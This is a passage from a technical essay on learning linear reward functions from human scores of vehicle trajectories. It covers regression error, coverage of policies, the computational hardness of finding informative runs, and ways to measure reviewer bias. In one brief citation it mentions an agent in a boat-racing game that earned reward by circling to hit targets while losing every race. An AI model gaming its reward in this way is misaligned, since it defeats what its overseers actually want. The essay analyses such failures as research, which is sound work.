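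Adding an intercept to the regression removes this distortion. The predicted score becomes $\hat b + \hat w\cdot\psi(\tau_i)$, where $\hat b$ is an extra number that the regression fits and the planner does not use. In the example, the regression gives $\hat b = 2$ and the true weights, 0.5 and 0.4. Theorem 2 still holds, with $\delta$ now the largest error after subtracting the reviewer's constant. Inside the convex hull, the weights of each policy's combination add up to 1, so the constant counts once for each policy and cancels in their difference. Outside the hull, it cancels only if the two combinations have the same sum of weights, with weights on negated copies counted as negative.

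If every scored run has the same length and the features add up to 1 at every step, the regression cannot distinguish an intercept from adding the same amount to every weight. This doesn't matter while all policies run equally long, but it does if a policy can end its run early, because a bonus on every step favours running longer and a penalty favours stopping. Scoring runs of different lengths removes the ambiguity.

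### The best policy is unknown

Burchfiel and colleagues call their result a useful check after training because everything in it except the scoring error is "easily calculated", but this holds for only some of the other terms. The regression error can be calculated, and so can the chosen policy's coverage factor, by computing the feature totals of $\hat\pi$ once the planner has returned it and then solving the programme. The general limit, $(\alpha(\pi^*)+\alpha(\hat\pi))(\delta+\varepsilon)$, also contains the coverage factor of the best policy, which can't be calculated because which policy is best depends on the true weights, and these are unknown.

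Checking only the chosen policy can therefore be misleading. Suppose the reviewer has again scored runs with totals of (8, 2) and (5, 5), and the new map offers a policy with totals of (6, 4) as well as policy B. If the planner picks the (6, 4) policy, its coverage factor is 1, so the check shows no problem. But if the reviewer prefers gravel strongly enough, B is the best policy. Its coverage factor is 3, and the limit on the loss is $4(\delta+\varepsilon)$.

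The difficulty disappears when the comparison is with a known alternative, such as the policy already in use. Theorem 1 applies to any list of feature totals, including the difference between two policies' totals. In the original example, the scored runs are all on road, all on gravel and half on each. A and B differ by (6, −6), which is 0.6 of the road run minus 0.6 of the gravel run, so the difference has a coverage factor of 1.2. Since $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, A's true advantage over B exceeds its learned advantage, −0.6, by at most 1.2. B is therefore at most 0.6 worse than A, and the actual loss was exactly 0.6.

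A limit against the unknown best policy requires the largest coverage factor of any achievable policy. Listing the policies is hopeless: four possible moves on each of 1,350 squares give more than $10^{800}$ deterministic policies, those that take a fixed action in each state. The duality of linear programming offers another route. With the negated copies included, and provided the runs' totals span all $k$ dimensions,

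$$\max_\pi \alpha(\mu(\pi)) = \max_{\pi,\,z}\ z\cdot\mu(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |z\cdot\psi(\tau_i)| \le 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The vector $z$ is an error in the reward weights that changes the total reward of each scored run by at most 1. The maximisation finds the policy whose value such an error can change most. Searching over the policy and $z$ together is harder than finding one with the other fixed, which is ordinary planning with the reward $z\cdot\phi(s)$ if $z$ is fixed and a linear programme if the policy is fixed.

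Kellner and Theobald (2014), in *Sum of Squares Certificates for Containment of H-polytopes in V-polytopes*, treat this maximum as a geometric problem of deciding whether a region described by inequalities lies inside the convex hull of given points. It does exactly when the maximum is at most 1. Freund and Orlin proved in 1985 that the problem is co-NP-complete, which means that a point outside the hull is easy to check once supplied, but no known method decides every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Villanueva and Houska (2026) explain in *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* that the difficulty arises because a region described by inequalities may have exponentially many corners. The achievable feature totals form such a region.

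The exact calculation is manageable with few features. Each flat face of the hull gives one candidate for $z$, and solving one planning problem per face identifies the worst policy. For 30 runs and their negated copies, the hull has at most 3,192 faces with five features and at most about 12 billion with 20, according to a formula that Kellner and Theobald quote.

Two faster calculations give an upper bound on the largest coverage factor. Kellner and Theobald construct a sequence of optimisation problems whose answers approach the maximum from above, so stopping early still gives a valid bound. A simpler method is to pick $k$ scored runs with linearly independent totals. Every policy's totals are then a unique linear combination of those runs' totals, and each coefficient is a linear function of the policy's totals. Two planning problems per coefficient find its largest and smallest possible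 values, so five features require ten problems. The sum of the coefficients' largest absolute values is at least as large as any policy's coverage factor.

Any of these limits may be very pessimistic, because the worst-covered policy may be one that no sensible reviewer would want, such as circling forever in a thicket. Assuming a limit on the scoring error narrows the search to policies that are best under some reward consistent with the scores.

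### Filling the gaps

A program can also generate runs where coverage is poor and submit them for scoring. Burchfiel and colleagues find this attractive when scores are scarce but argue that it is computationally hard. Finding a policy with prescribed feature totals is strongly NP-hard (their Theorem 3), so no known method solves every case in polynomial time, even if all the numbers involved are small.

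The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a decision process. The puzzle is a list of clauses with three variables each, some of them negated, such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The decision process starts by picking a clause at random, and the agent picks one of its variables to make the clause true. This choice adds −1 to the variable's feature, or +1 if the variable is negated in the clause. The agent then moves to that variable's state, where it declares the variable true, adding +1 to the feature, or false, adding −1. The target is a total of zero for every feature.

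A deterministic policy makes the same declaration about a variable whichever clause led to it. The policy's totals are all zero only if every declaration agrees with every clause that relied on it, which means the policy has solved the puzzle.

A randomised policy can reach the target of zero even when the puzzle has no solution. For example, a puzzle might have one clause that requires $a$ to be true and another that requires it to be false, with the variable repeated to fill the three places in each. The first clause contributes −1 half the time and the second contributes +1 half the time, so together they average zero. Declaring $a$ true or false by coin toss also adds zero on average, so the policy reaches its target. The same method works for any list of clauses, because the agent can choose the probability of declaring a variable true to cancel what the clauses contributed. Burchfiel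 and colleagues allow randomised policies in their definition, but their proof works only for deterministic ones.

With randomisation the task is a linear programme. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, $D(s)$ the probability of starting in $s$, and $T(s\mid s',a)$ the probability of moving from $s'$ to $s$ under action $a$. A policy with feature totals $p$ exists exactly when these conditions have a solution:

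$$\sum_a x(s,a) = D(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a} x(s',a)\,T(s\mid s',a), \qquad x(s,a)\ge 0, \qquad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\phi(s) = p.$$

The first condition balances the visits to each state against the starts and arrivals there. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) prove that any $x$ satisfying the first two conditions belongs to a policy that chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$. On a desktop computer, they solved a closely related programme in under three seconds for a grid of 1,024 squares and in about ten minutes for one of 65,536.

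The problem becomes hard again if the policy must be deterministic. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) prove in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* that deciding whether such a policy can reach given levels of even two reward totals is NP-complete. They still approximate the achievable trade-offs for models with tens of thousands of states. They want deterministic policies partly for reproducibility and easier debugging, which matter less for a policy used only to produce recordings.

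Coverage rarely requires trajectories that hit an exact total. Theorem 3 concerns the difficulty of finding a policy that produces prescribed totals. Burchfiel and colleagues summarise it as showing that it is hard to find a policy producing "maximally informative" trajectories, but prescribed totals need not be informative. Trajectories near the edges of what is achievable cover everything between them, and ordinary planning finds policies at those edges.

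One way to choose such policies is to use a barycentric spanner, a set of $k$ policies whose feature totals can be linearly combined to give those of any other policy, with no coefficient larger than a constant $C$ in absolute value. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) describes how to construct one for any $C$ above 1 by solving on the order of $k^2\log k$ planning problems, each with a different linear reward. Scoring these policies limits the coverage factor of every achievable policy, including the still unknown best one, to $Ck$, which is 10 for five features and $C = 2$.

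When there are many features, scoring more runs gives a better guarantee. Hazan and colleagues show how to select at most $12k$ points from a finite pool so that every other point in the pool is a linear combination of them, with coefficients whose squares sum to at most 1. The absolute values of the coefficients therefore sum to at most $\sqrt{12k}$. For a pool of recorded runs with 100 features, scoring up to 1,200 selected runs guarantees a coverage factor of at most 35 throughout the pool's convex hull, compared with 200 for a spanner with $C = 2$.

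However, the reviewer scores individual runs, while a policy's feature totals are averages over many runs. A policy that follows the road in half its runs and gravel in the other half may have totals of (5, 5) even though no single run does. When chance makes a policy's runs differ, the program can record several runs of each selected policy and enter their average feature totals and average score as a single row. That row's scoring error is at most $\delta$, and its totals approach the policy's as the number of runs grows.

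## Why the fitted model does not reveal the scoring error

Well-chosen runs keep the coverage factor small, but the limit on policy loss also depends on $\delta+\varepsilon$. We can calculate $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$, because nobody recorded the true scores.

The model's fit is not a reliable guide to $\delta$, because a simple reward can reproduce badly mistaken scores when the errors look like a different set of reward weights. These are the errors that lead the planner to choose the wrong policy. A poor fit can still reveal errors that no simple reward would reproduce.

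### The part that regression absorbs

Stack the scoring errors in a list $\eta$, so that the given scores are $\tilde v = Mw + \eta$, where each row of $M$ holds one run's feature totals. If the runs are varied enough to determine the weights, the errors split in exactly one way into

$$\eta = Md + e.$$

Here $d$ is a change in the reward weights, and $e$ is a remainder that is orthogonal to every feature: multiply each run's entry in $e$ by that run's total of any one feature, add up the products, and the sum is zero. Substituting this into the scores gives

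$$\tilde v = M(w+d) + e.$$

Least squares makes the residuals orthogonal to the features, so it returns $\hat w = w+d$ and leaves $e$ as the residuals. The learned value of a policy $\pi$ is off by $d\cdot\mu(\pi)$, whatever $e$ is. The residuals therefore measure only the part of the errors that doesn't affect the learned value.

In the vehicle example, the errors on the road, gravel and mixed runs were −1, +1 and 0. The runs have totals of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5), so changing the weights by $d = (-0.1, +0.1)$ produces exactly these errors. This leaves $e$ at zero, which is why the fit was perfect. Someone who estimated $\delta$ from the residuals would calculate the $2(\delta+\varepsilon)$ limit as zero, but the actual loss is 0.6.

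More trajectories do not help if the reviewer scores them with the same bias. A run with totals $(a, b)$ receives

$$0.5a + 0.4b - 0.1a + 0.1b = 0.4a + 0.5b,$$

so a thousand further scores would fit the learned weights as exactly as the first three. An error-free reviewer who really preferred gravel, with true weights of 0.4 and 0.5, would hand in the same thousand scores. Policy B is right for that reviewer and wrong for the biased one. No calculation on the scores can separate the two reviewers, because it would start from the same numbers in both cases.

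Control engineers face the same problem when they estimate how a machine responds to its inputs. Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Bounded Noise* that if the disturbances are a linear function of the measured quantities, engineers cannot use the data to distinguish the true parameters from the true parameters plus that function.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study an agent that observes a possibly corrupted reward between 0 and 1 in each state. They prove that if every reward function and every corruption is possible, no agent can bring its worst-case loss below half of the largest worst-case loss that any agent can have. To prove this, they pair every true reward function with a second one, equal to one minus the first, and construct a corruption that makes the observed rewards identical.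 The agent cannot tell the two cases apart, so it acts the same way in both. Its true rewards over $t$ steps in the two cases add up to $t$, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other.

A limit on the size of the errors would exclude most such mirror images. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming such a limit but decided against it because all their examples violate it. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high observed reward by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. A rating form with fixed ends limits a reviewer's error to the width of the scale, provided the true scores also lie on it. That limit is too large for the theorem to exclude any policy inside the convex hull.

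Unlike bias, independent errors seldom line up with the features, so the fit absorbs only part of them. If the errors on 30 runs are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, a regression with five features absorbs on average 5/30 of their summed squares and leaves 25/30 in the residuals. The absorbed share shrinks as the number of runs grows, but an error proportional to a feature never appears in the residuals, however many runs there are.

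The simulations by Burchfiel and colleagues include only the more visible kind of error. The researchers either rounded the scores or changed each one by a random percentage, equally likely to be up or down. With changes of up to 100%, the learned policy was still almost 0.8 times as good as the best one after nine random trajectories. This is good evidence that the method is robust to haphazard scoring, but it doesn't show how the method copes with a reviewer who consistently gives gravel too much credit.

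### A partly visible error

Suppose the reviewer also scores the mixed run 1 too high. The errors are now −1, +1 and +1, so $\delta$ is still 1.

| Trajectory | True score | Given score | Least-squares prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All road | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | −0.33 |
| All gravel | 4 | 5 | 5.33 | −0.33 |
| Half and half | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.83 | +0.67 |

Least squares gives weights of about 0.43 for road and 0.53 for gravel, with $\varepsilon = 0.67$. The residuals now show that something is wrong, but they are smaller than the scoring errors. The largest is on the mixed run, although all three errors have the same size. Deleting the mixed run because of its residual would leave two runs that fit perfectly, and gravel's weight would still be higher by 0.1. The planner picks B and loses 0.6 with or without the mixed run.

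The problem is detectable from the scores because the mixed run's feature totals are the average of the other two runs' totals, so under any linear reward its score must also be the average of theirs. The other two scores average 4.5, but the mixed run received 5.5, a discrepancy of 1. If no error is larger than $t$, the mixed run's error accounts for at most $t$ of this discrepancy and the average of the other two errors for at most another $t$, so $t$ is at least 0.5. Weights of 0.45 and 0.55 reach this minimum, since they predict 4.5 and 5.5 for the other two runs and 5 for the mixed run, missing every score by exactly 0.5.

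Every cross-check that the scores allow works like this one. Take any numbers $n_1,\dots,n_r$ for which the feature totals cancel, so that $\sum_i n_i\psi(\tau_i) = 0$. The true scores cancel too, and only errors remain:

$$\Big|\sum_i n_i\tilde v_i\Big| = \Big|\sum_i n_i\eta_i\Big| \le \delta\sum_i|n_i|.$$

In the example, $n = (-1, -1, 2)$ gives $2 \le 4\delta$. With $r$ runs and $k$ features there are $r-k$ independent cross-checks of this kind, so the example has one. An error passes all of them if it changes the scores exactly as a change of weights would.

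### Held-out scores

A standard way to catch overfitting in machine learning is to fit the model to part of the data and test its predictions on the rest. A regression with as many features as runs, for example, can match its training scores exactly, including their random errors, and then predict new scores badly.

However, held-out scores from the same reviewers cannot expose a bias that is also in the training scores. The reviewer who over-credits gravel would give a new run with totals of (8, 2) a score of 4.2. The learned reward also predicts 4.2, so the test shows no error, even though the true score is 4.8. The test measures $\varepsilon$ on new runs but still does not compare given scores with true scores. Similarly, El Asri and colleagues' test on held-out telephone calls measured how well their reward predicted callers' ratings, but not how well those ratings expressed what the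 callers valued.

A learned reward can also do well on held-out data and still lead to bad behaviour when the human judgments are sound. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), rewards learned from pairwise comparisons were about as accurate on held-out comparisons as on the training data, but policies optimised for them earned far less true reward than policies trained on the true reward directly. The cause was causal confusion, in which a learned reward credits things that merely accompany the preferred behaviour. Reviewer bias is a further reason that a learned reward can predict held-out judgments well but produce a poor policy.

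### A lower limit but no upper limit

Let $\varepsilon_{\min}$ be the smallest largest residual that any weights can achieve:

$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \min_u \max_i |u\cdot\psi(\tau_i) - \tilde v_i|.$$

If the true reward is linear in the features and every human score is within $\delta$ of it, a fit that minimises the largest residual has a regression error of at most $\delta$.

The largest least-squares residual, however, can exceed $\delta$. In the earlier case of 99 short runs and one long one, it was 5.5 although $\delta$ was 1. The root-mean-square residual of a least-squares fit is at most $\varepsilon_{\min}$, and therefore at most $\delta$, because no weights give a smaller one and a root mean square never exceeds the largest absolute value. In the partly visible case, the root-mean-square residual is 0.47, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 1.

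The scores cannot support a higher lower limit than $\varepsilon_{\min}$, because the weights that achieve it might be the true ones. Nor do they support any upper limit. The given scores of 4, 5 and 5.5 are compatible with very different reviewers:

| True weights (road, gravel) | True scores | Scoring errors | $\delta$ | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.55) | 4.5, 5.5, 5 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | 0.5 | B |
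| (0.5, 0.4) | 5, 4, 4.5 | −1, +1, +1 | 1 | A |
| (0.9, 0) | 9, 0, 4.5 | −5, +5, +1 | 5 | A |

Other weights can give any value of $\delta$ from 0.5 upwards. Anyone who finds the last row implausible is relying on knowledge of the reviewer, not on the three scores.

Residuals can therefore show that an assumed error bound is too small, but not that it is large enough. A bound of 0.4 is too small here because no weights reproduce all three scores to within 0.4. Some weights do reproduce them to within 0.5, but the true bound is 1, and assuming 0.5 rules out the true weights.

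Brändle and colleagues recommend a similar check for random disturbances, where the assumption concerns their covariance, a measure of their typical size. In a simulation, they made the standard deviation 10% larger than assumed. With enough data, no parameters fitted their assumptions, which exposed the mistake. An older method still returned a set of parameters that was supposed to contain the true ones with probability 0.95, but did so with frequency 0.93. The check worked because the simulated disturbances were independent of one another, so their size showed in the data. A biased reviewer's errors can be ten times larger than assumed and still be undetectable in the data.

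### Estimating the bound when errors are random

With suitable random errors, the lower limit rises to the true bound as scores accumulate. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and input plus a disturbance. The paper also extends its central result to any measured response that is linear in known quantities, and a trajectory score is such a response. Getting from that result to the error bound takes little more than the triangle inequality.

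Suppose every scoring error comes from a distribution that extends from $-\delta_{\max}$ to $\delta_{\max}$. The largest error among the scored runs, $\delta$, can be smaller than $\delta_{\max}$. Let $\bar w$ be weights that achieve $\varepsilon_{\min}$. Their residual on run $i$ has the size $|\eta_i + (w-\bar w)\cdot\psi(\tau_i)|$, which gives

$$0 \;\le\; \delta_{\max} - \varepsilon_{\min} \;\le\; \underbrace{\delta_{\max} - \max_i|\eta_i|}_{\text{no error has come close to the bound}} + \underbrace{\max_i|(w-\bar w)\cdot\psi(\tau_i)|}_{\text{the weights are still uncertain}}.$$

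This restates Theorem 3.5 of Li and colleagues for scores. The first term shrinks because a longer series of errors is more likely to include a large one. If errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the chance that 30 errors all stay below 0.9 in size is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%.

The second term shrinks because runs with large errors rule out wrong weights. Wrong weights shift the prediction for a run. If the error on that run is already close to the bound and the shift adds to it, the residual exceeds $\delta_{\max}$, but the residuals of $\bar w$ never exceed $\delta_{\max}$. Each such run therefore excludes weights that are wrong in one direction, and enough of these runs exclude wrong weights in every direction.

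When the chance of an error within a small distance of the bound is at least proportional to that distance, the gap between $\varepsilon_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$ shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations (their Corollary 3.6). Yi and Neykov (2021), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for the $\ell_{\infty}$ Estimator in Linear Regression with Uniform Noise*, find the same rate for the error in the weights when the noise is uniform. With least squares, the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) extends this type of analysis to nonlinear systems, where the rate also depends on how often the noise comes close to its bound.

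Because $\varepsilon_{\min}$ approaches the error bound $\delta$ from below, using it in place of $\delta$ would make the limit on policy loss too low. Li and colleagues therefore add a correction that shrinks as data accumulate. They prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the corrected estimate is at least as large as the true bound (Theorem 3.7). But the size of the correction depends on how often errors come close to the bound, which the scores don't show. In simulations of a Boeing 747's flight, they replaced the theoretical correction with a formula of the same order and a tunable factor, which they set to 0.01. The corrected estimate then approached the true bound from above. They could check this because they had generated the disturbances themselves.

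### Where human reviewers break the assumptions

The effect of the assumptions is easiest to see when many different runs share the same feature totals. Any weights give all of these runs the same prediction, so $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is half the difference between the highest and lowest errors.

| Errors on runs with the same totals | $\varepsilon_{\min}$ approaches | True bound |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1, all values equally likely | 1 | 1 |
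| Between −0.5 and 1, with mean zero | 0.75 | 1 |
| Between 0 and 1, all values equally likely | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, 30 runs already give an average estimate of 0.94. In the other rows, the estimate stays too low no matter how many runs the reviewer scores.

Li and colleagues assume that each disturbance is independent of the earlier ones and of the quantities that multiply the unknown weights. For scores, this means the error must not depend on what the run contains. The reviewer who over-credits gravel violates this condition, but $\varepsilon_{\min}$ stays at zero. Fatigue, a shared training manual or a memory of the previous run can also make errors depend on one another.

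The next requirement is that errors average to zero. Habitual generosity or severity is enough to violate it, and so is a mistaken rule. *Averaging Bias* (2026) considers raters who should pass a text only if all its parts are faithful to the source but who pass it once enough parts are. These raters err only towards leniency. The paper's test for this mistake compares the ratings with a language model's separate judgments of the parts, so it relies on information that the ratings don't contain.

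Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift what people reward when they compare language model outputs. If such shifts are independent across raters and over time and centre on a stable preference, averaging reduces them. A persistent shift in one direction remains after averaging, even when the raters' states are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test the stress hypothesis and have no data yet, but their distinction between the two cases doesn't depend on whether stress is the cause.

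The errors must also come close to the bound in both directions. *On the Sample Complexity of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (2024) explains that they need not reach it exactly but must have some chance of coming arbitrarily close. Human reviewers may make large mistakes very rarely. If an error above 0.9 occurs once in a thousand scores, there is a 97% chance that a set of 30 scores contains none, and the estimate does not show that such errors occur. Yi and Neykov caution that when errors near the bound are too rare, minimising the largest residual may perform poorly, or fail to find the true weights even with unlimited data.

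Scoring errors may have no useful bound. A reviewer who occasionally types 1 instead of 10 makes errors far outside the usual range, and the estimated bound jumps whenever one enters the data. Li and colleagues note that their method does not converge for normally distributed errors, which have no bound.

Rounding probably comes closest to meeting these conditions, at least when true scores are spread evenly over many steps of the scale. But the rating form sets the bound for rounding, so nobody needs to estimate it.

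### A missing feature

$\varepsilon_{\min}$ is guaranteed to be a lower limit on $\delta$ only if the true reward is linear in the chosen features. The earlier scores of 4, 5 and 5.5 could come from a reviewer who makes no errors, whose true weights are 0.4 for road and 0.5 for gravel, and who also values river crossings. Only the mixed run included a crossing, which was worth 1 point. Every score is then correct and $\delta$ is zero, but $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is still 0.5 because the regression has no feature for river crossings. If neither policy on the new map crosses a river, B is the right choice.

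If unrecorded features change the true score of any run by at most $\rho$, the argument for the lower limit gives only

$$\varepsilon_{\min} \le \delta + \rho.$$

A large residual is evidence of a bad score, a missing feature or both. The low ratings from telephone callers who had accepted an unplanned appointment had large residuals because the model was missing a feature.

The same ambiguity arises when robots learn from physical corrections. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table, when the robot's model has no feature for distance from the table. Their method estimates the person's goal and a number for how well that goal explains the pushes. Zero means the person acts at random, and higher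 values mean the person acts more consistently with the goal. If the value is low for every goal in the model, Bobu and colleagues conclude that the model lacks something the person cares about, and the robot can give the correction less influence.

A poor fit does not prove that the model is at fault, because a person who pushed the robot carelessly would also produce one. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit can mislead too. A model without the right feature may explain a person's input fairly well with the features it has, so that the missing feature looks like slight noise. They expect this to happen more often with more flexible models, and they suggest collecting much more input, and more varied input, until no wrong goal can explain it.

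Inspecting the recordings can help identify missing features. If all the runs with large positive residuals cross a river, adding a feature for river crossings will probably improve the fit. But it could do so whether the reviewer values river crossings or merely finds them impressive and scores them too high, so we can't tell from the better fit which is true.

Adding features also makes scoring errors harder to detect, because the model can fit more sets of scores exactly. With a river feature, the vehicle example has three features and three runs, and for any three scores there are weights that reproduce them exactly. The image-feature experiment by Burchfiel and colleagues had far more features than runs. If the runs' feature totals were linearly independent, some weights would fit any list of scores exactly, even random numbers. Small residuals in such a fit are therefore not evidence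 that the reviewer scored accurately.

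## Measuring reviewers' errors while scores are collected

A regression can fit biased scores perfectly, so evidence about the size of the scoring errors has to come from elsewhere. The rating form provides some before anyone scores a run. To get more during collection, reviewers have to score some runs twice or score runs whose true scores are already known.

### Rounding

On a form with steps of width $h$, rounding to the nearest step adds an error of at most $h/2$. If the form takes whole numbers and rounding is the only error, Theorem 2 limits the policy loss to $1 + 2\varepsilon$. If the reviewer's opinion is off by up to $m$ before rounding, the total error is at most $m + h/2$.

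The organisers know $h$ in advance, but the limit of $h/2$ holds only if the reviewer treats the steps as equal. On a five-point form, a reviewer who reserves 5 for perfect runs and gives a 4 to every run with a true score between 3.5 and 4.9 makes errors of up to 0.9.

Rounding is often a small part of the total error. If true scores are spread evenly within each step, the rounding error has a variance of $h^2/12$, where $h$ is the step size. El Asri and colleagues used this figure in simulations with scores from 0 to 10, where the other noise had a variance of 1. Rounding to whole numbers therefore contributed less than 8% of the variance, so a finer scale would have removed little of the noise.

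### The ends of the scale

When a run deserves more than the highest permitted score, the reviewer can only give the highest score, so the error is negative. The error is positive when a run deserves less than the lowest permitted score. Ordinary inconsistency also becomes lopsided near the ends of the scale. For example, if the maximum is 10, a reviewer who wavers between 9 and 11 has to write 9 or 10.

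These errors depend on how good the run is, so they can correlate with the features. In the vehicle example, an error-free reviewer would give the road, gravel and mixed runs 5, 4 and 4.5. If the highest score on the form is 4, all three runs get a 4. Weights of 0.4 for both surfaces fit these scores exactly, so the learned reward no longer reflects the reviewer's preference for road. Policies A and B tie under these weights, and a planner that picks B loses 0.6.

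Scores that cluster at one end of a scale are a warning sign. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected human ratings of chatbot answers on scales from 0 to 4, and the average rating for coherence was 3.64. They conclude that coherence is no longer difficult for strong models. With scores this close to the maximum, the scale also leaves reviewers little room to record that one coherent answer is better than another.

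The range of the scale also limits the error, but this limit is too loose to exclude any policy inside the convex hull. Even a score in the middle of the scale can be off by half the range, which makes $2\delta$ equal to the whole range.

### Scoring the same run twice

If a run has one true score and receives two given scores, the true score cancels in their difference:

$$\tilde v - \tilde v' = \eta - \eta', \qquad |\tilde v - \tilde v'| \le |\eta| + |\eta'| \le 2\delta.$$

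So if the largest difference is $D$, then $\delta$ is at least $D/2$, provided $\delta$ bounds the errors in both rounds of scoring. This result holds without any assumption about randomness.

Repeating a single item can be enough to show that Theorem 2's limit on policy loss is nearly useless for an annotator. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings collected for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on rewards learned from people's judgments. One annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, a "Hello" and a chatbot's stock greeting in reply. Whatever the annotator's true rating was, at least one of these was off by 45 or more. The limit for this annotator is therefore at least 90 points on a 100-point scale, even though rounding accounts for at most half a point of error.

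That case is extreme. Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 exact repeats from a dataset called PRISM in which the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. The differences ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. In the wider set of 683 pairs of similar exchanges that the same person had rated, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of pairs.

$D$ gives only a lower limit, and it tends to grow as more repeats come in. The variance of the differences is a steadier measure of typical error. If each score contains an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, then

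$$\operatorname{Var}(\tilde v - \tilde v') = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2,$$

so half the variance of the differences estimates $\sigma^2$. For normally distributed errors, 30 repeated runs give $\sigma$ with a standard error of about 13%.

The choice of second reviewer determines which errors cancel. The error of reviewer $j$ on run $i$ can be written as

$$\eta_{ij} = s_i + p_{ij} + e_{ij},$$

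where $s_i$ is an error that all reviewers share, $p_{ij}$ is a lasting quirk of one reviewer, and $e_{ij}$ is drawn afresh each time. When one person scores a run twice, $s_i$ and $p_{ij}$ both cancel. With two people, only $s_i$ cancels. If half the variance is 0.25 for repeats by the same person and 1 for pairs of different people, lasting quirks account for the remaining 0.75. Some of that may be legitimate difference in taste, because comparing two people's errors presupposes a single standard that applies to both.

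Neither comparison reveals $s_i$. The reviewer who over-credits gravel gives the three runs 4, 5 and 4.5 on Monday and again on Friday, so $D = 0$ although $\delta = 1$. A colleague who over-credits gravel by the same amount would agree with every score. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about annotators who consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative", since their ratings pass every consistency test but measure informativeness instead of helpfulness.

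Reviewers who remember their first score can seem more consistent than they are, so organisers leave a gap before the repeat and hide the earlier answer. Changing the presentation is a stricter test. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. One annotator rated the harm of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons. For a vehicle, the equivalent test would be to show reviewers the same run filmed from another angle.

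### Planting runs with known scores

Organisers can detect shared bias by comparing a reviewer's scores with true scores obtained another way. In a simulator, a formula can supply the true score. Elsewhere, the person whose judgment counts has to work it out with unusual care, perhaps by scoring each stretch of a run separately. If the expert supplying the true scores has the same bias as the reviewer, the comparison won't reveal it.

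Suppose the organisers choose 60 runs at random from those awaiting scores, establish their true scores and slip them unmarked into the reviewer's work. Every given score turns out to be within $d$ of the true one. If more than 5% of the reviewer's scores were off by more than $d$, the chance of this result would be below

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046.$$

The organisers can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of scores err by more than $d$. The same calculation holds if they afterwards set $d$ to the largest of the 60 errors.

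This result limits the 95th percentile of the error sizes, so the remaining 5% of errors could be of any size. If the errors on 300 planted runs are all within $d$, that share drops to 1%, and with 3,000 runs it drops to 0.1%, but no number of planted runs brings it to zero.

Theorem 2 needs the error on every scored run to be within $\delta$. If 5% of errors exceed $d$, a set of 30 scores has a 79% chance of containing at least one of them. If the 60 planted runs and the 30 ordinary ones are random draws from one pool, the largest of the 90 errors has a one-in-three chance of falling on an ordinary run. Lowering this chance to 5% takes 570 planted runs, or 19 for each ordinary run. An organisation with 570 known scores would do better to fit the reward to those.

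A weaker guarantee still holds if no run has much weight in the combinations that cover the policies. Suppose $d = 1$ on a 10-point scale, the weights for each policy add up to 1, and none exceeds 0.05. If at most 5% of scores err by more than 1, there is less than a 2% chance that a set of 30 scores contains more than four such errors. Four scores could each be off by the full 10 points, 9 more than $d$, which would add at most $4\times 0.05\times 9 = 1.8$ to the error in a policy's value. The limit on the loss becomes $2(1 + 1.8 + \varepsilon) = 5.6 + 2\varepsilon$, compared with $2 + 2\varepsilon$ if every error were within $d$. The organisers can add the cap of 0.05 to the linear programme for the coverage factor, though the total weight may then rise above 1.

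The random choice matters because runs selected for coverage lie near the edges of what is achievable, and reviewers may judge such unusual runs less accurately than typical ones. If so, planted runs drawn from ordinary traffic would make the errors look too small.

Planted runs also show the direction of the errors. In the vehicle example, the known scores are 5 for the road run and 4 for the gravel run, so the reviewer's errors are −1 and +1. Divided by the feature totals of 10, these errors shift the learned weights by −0.1 and +0.1, and subtracting the shifts restores 0.5 and 0.4. But the two known scores would have determined both weights without the reviewer. The correction saves work only when the bias is simpler than the reward, for example when a hundred features matter and the organisers suspect that the reviewer gives too much credit for one.

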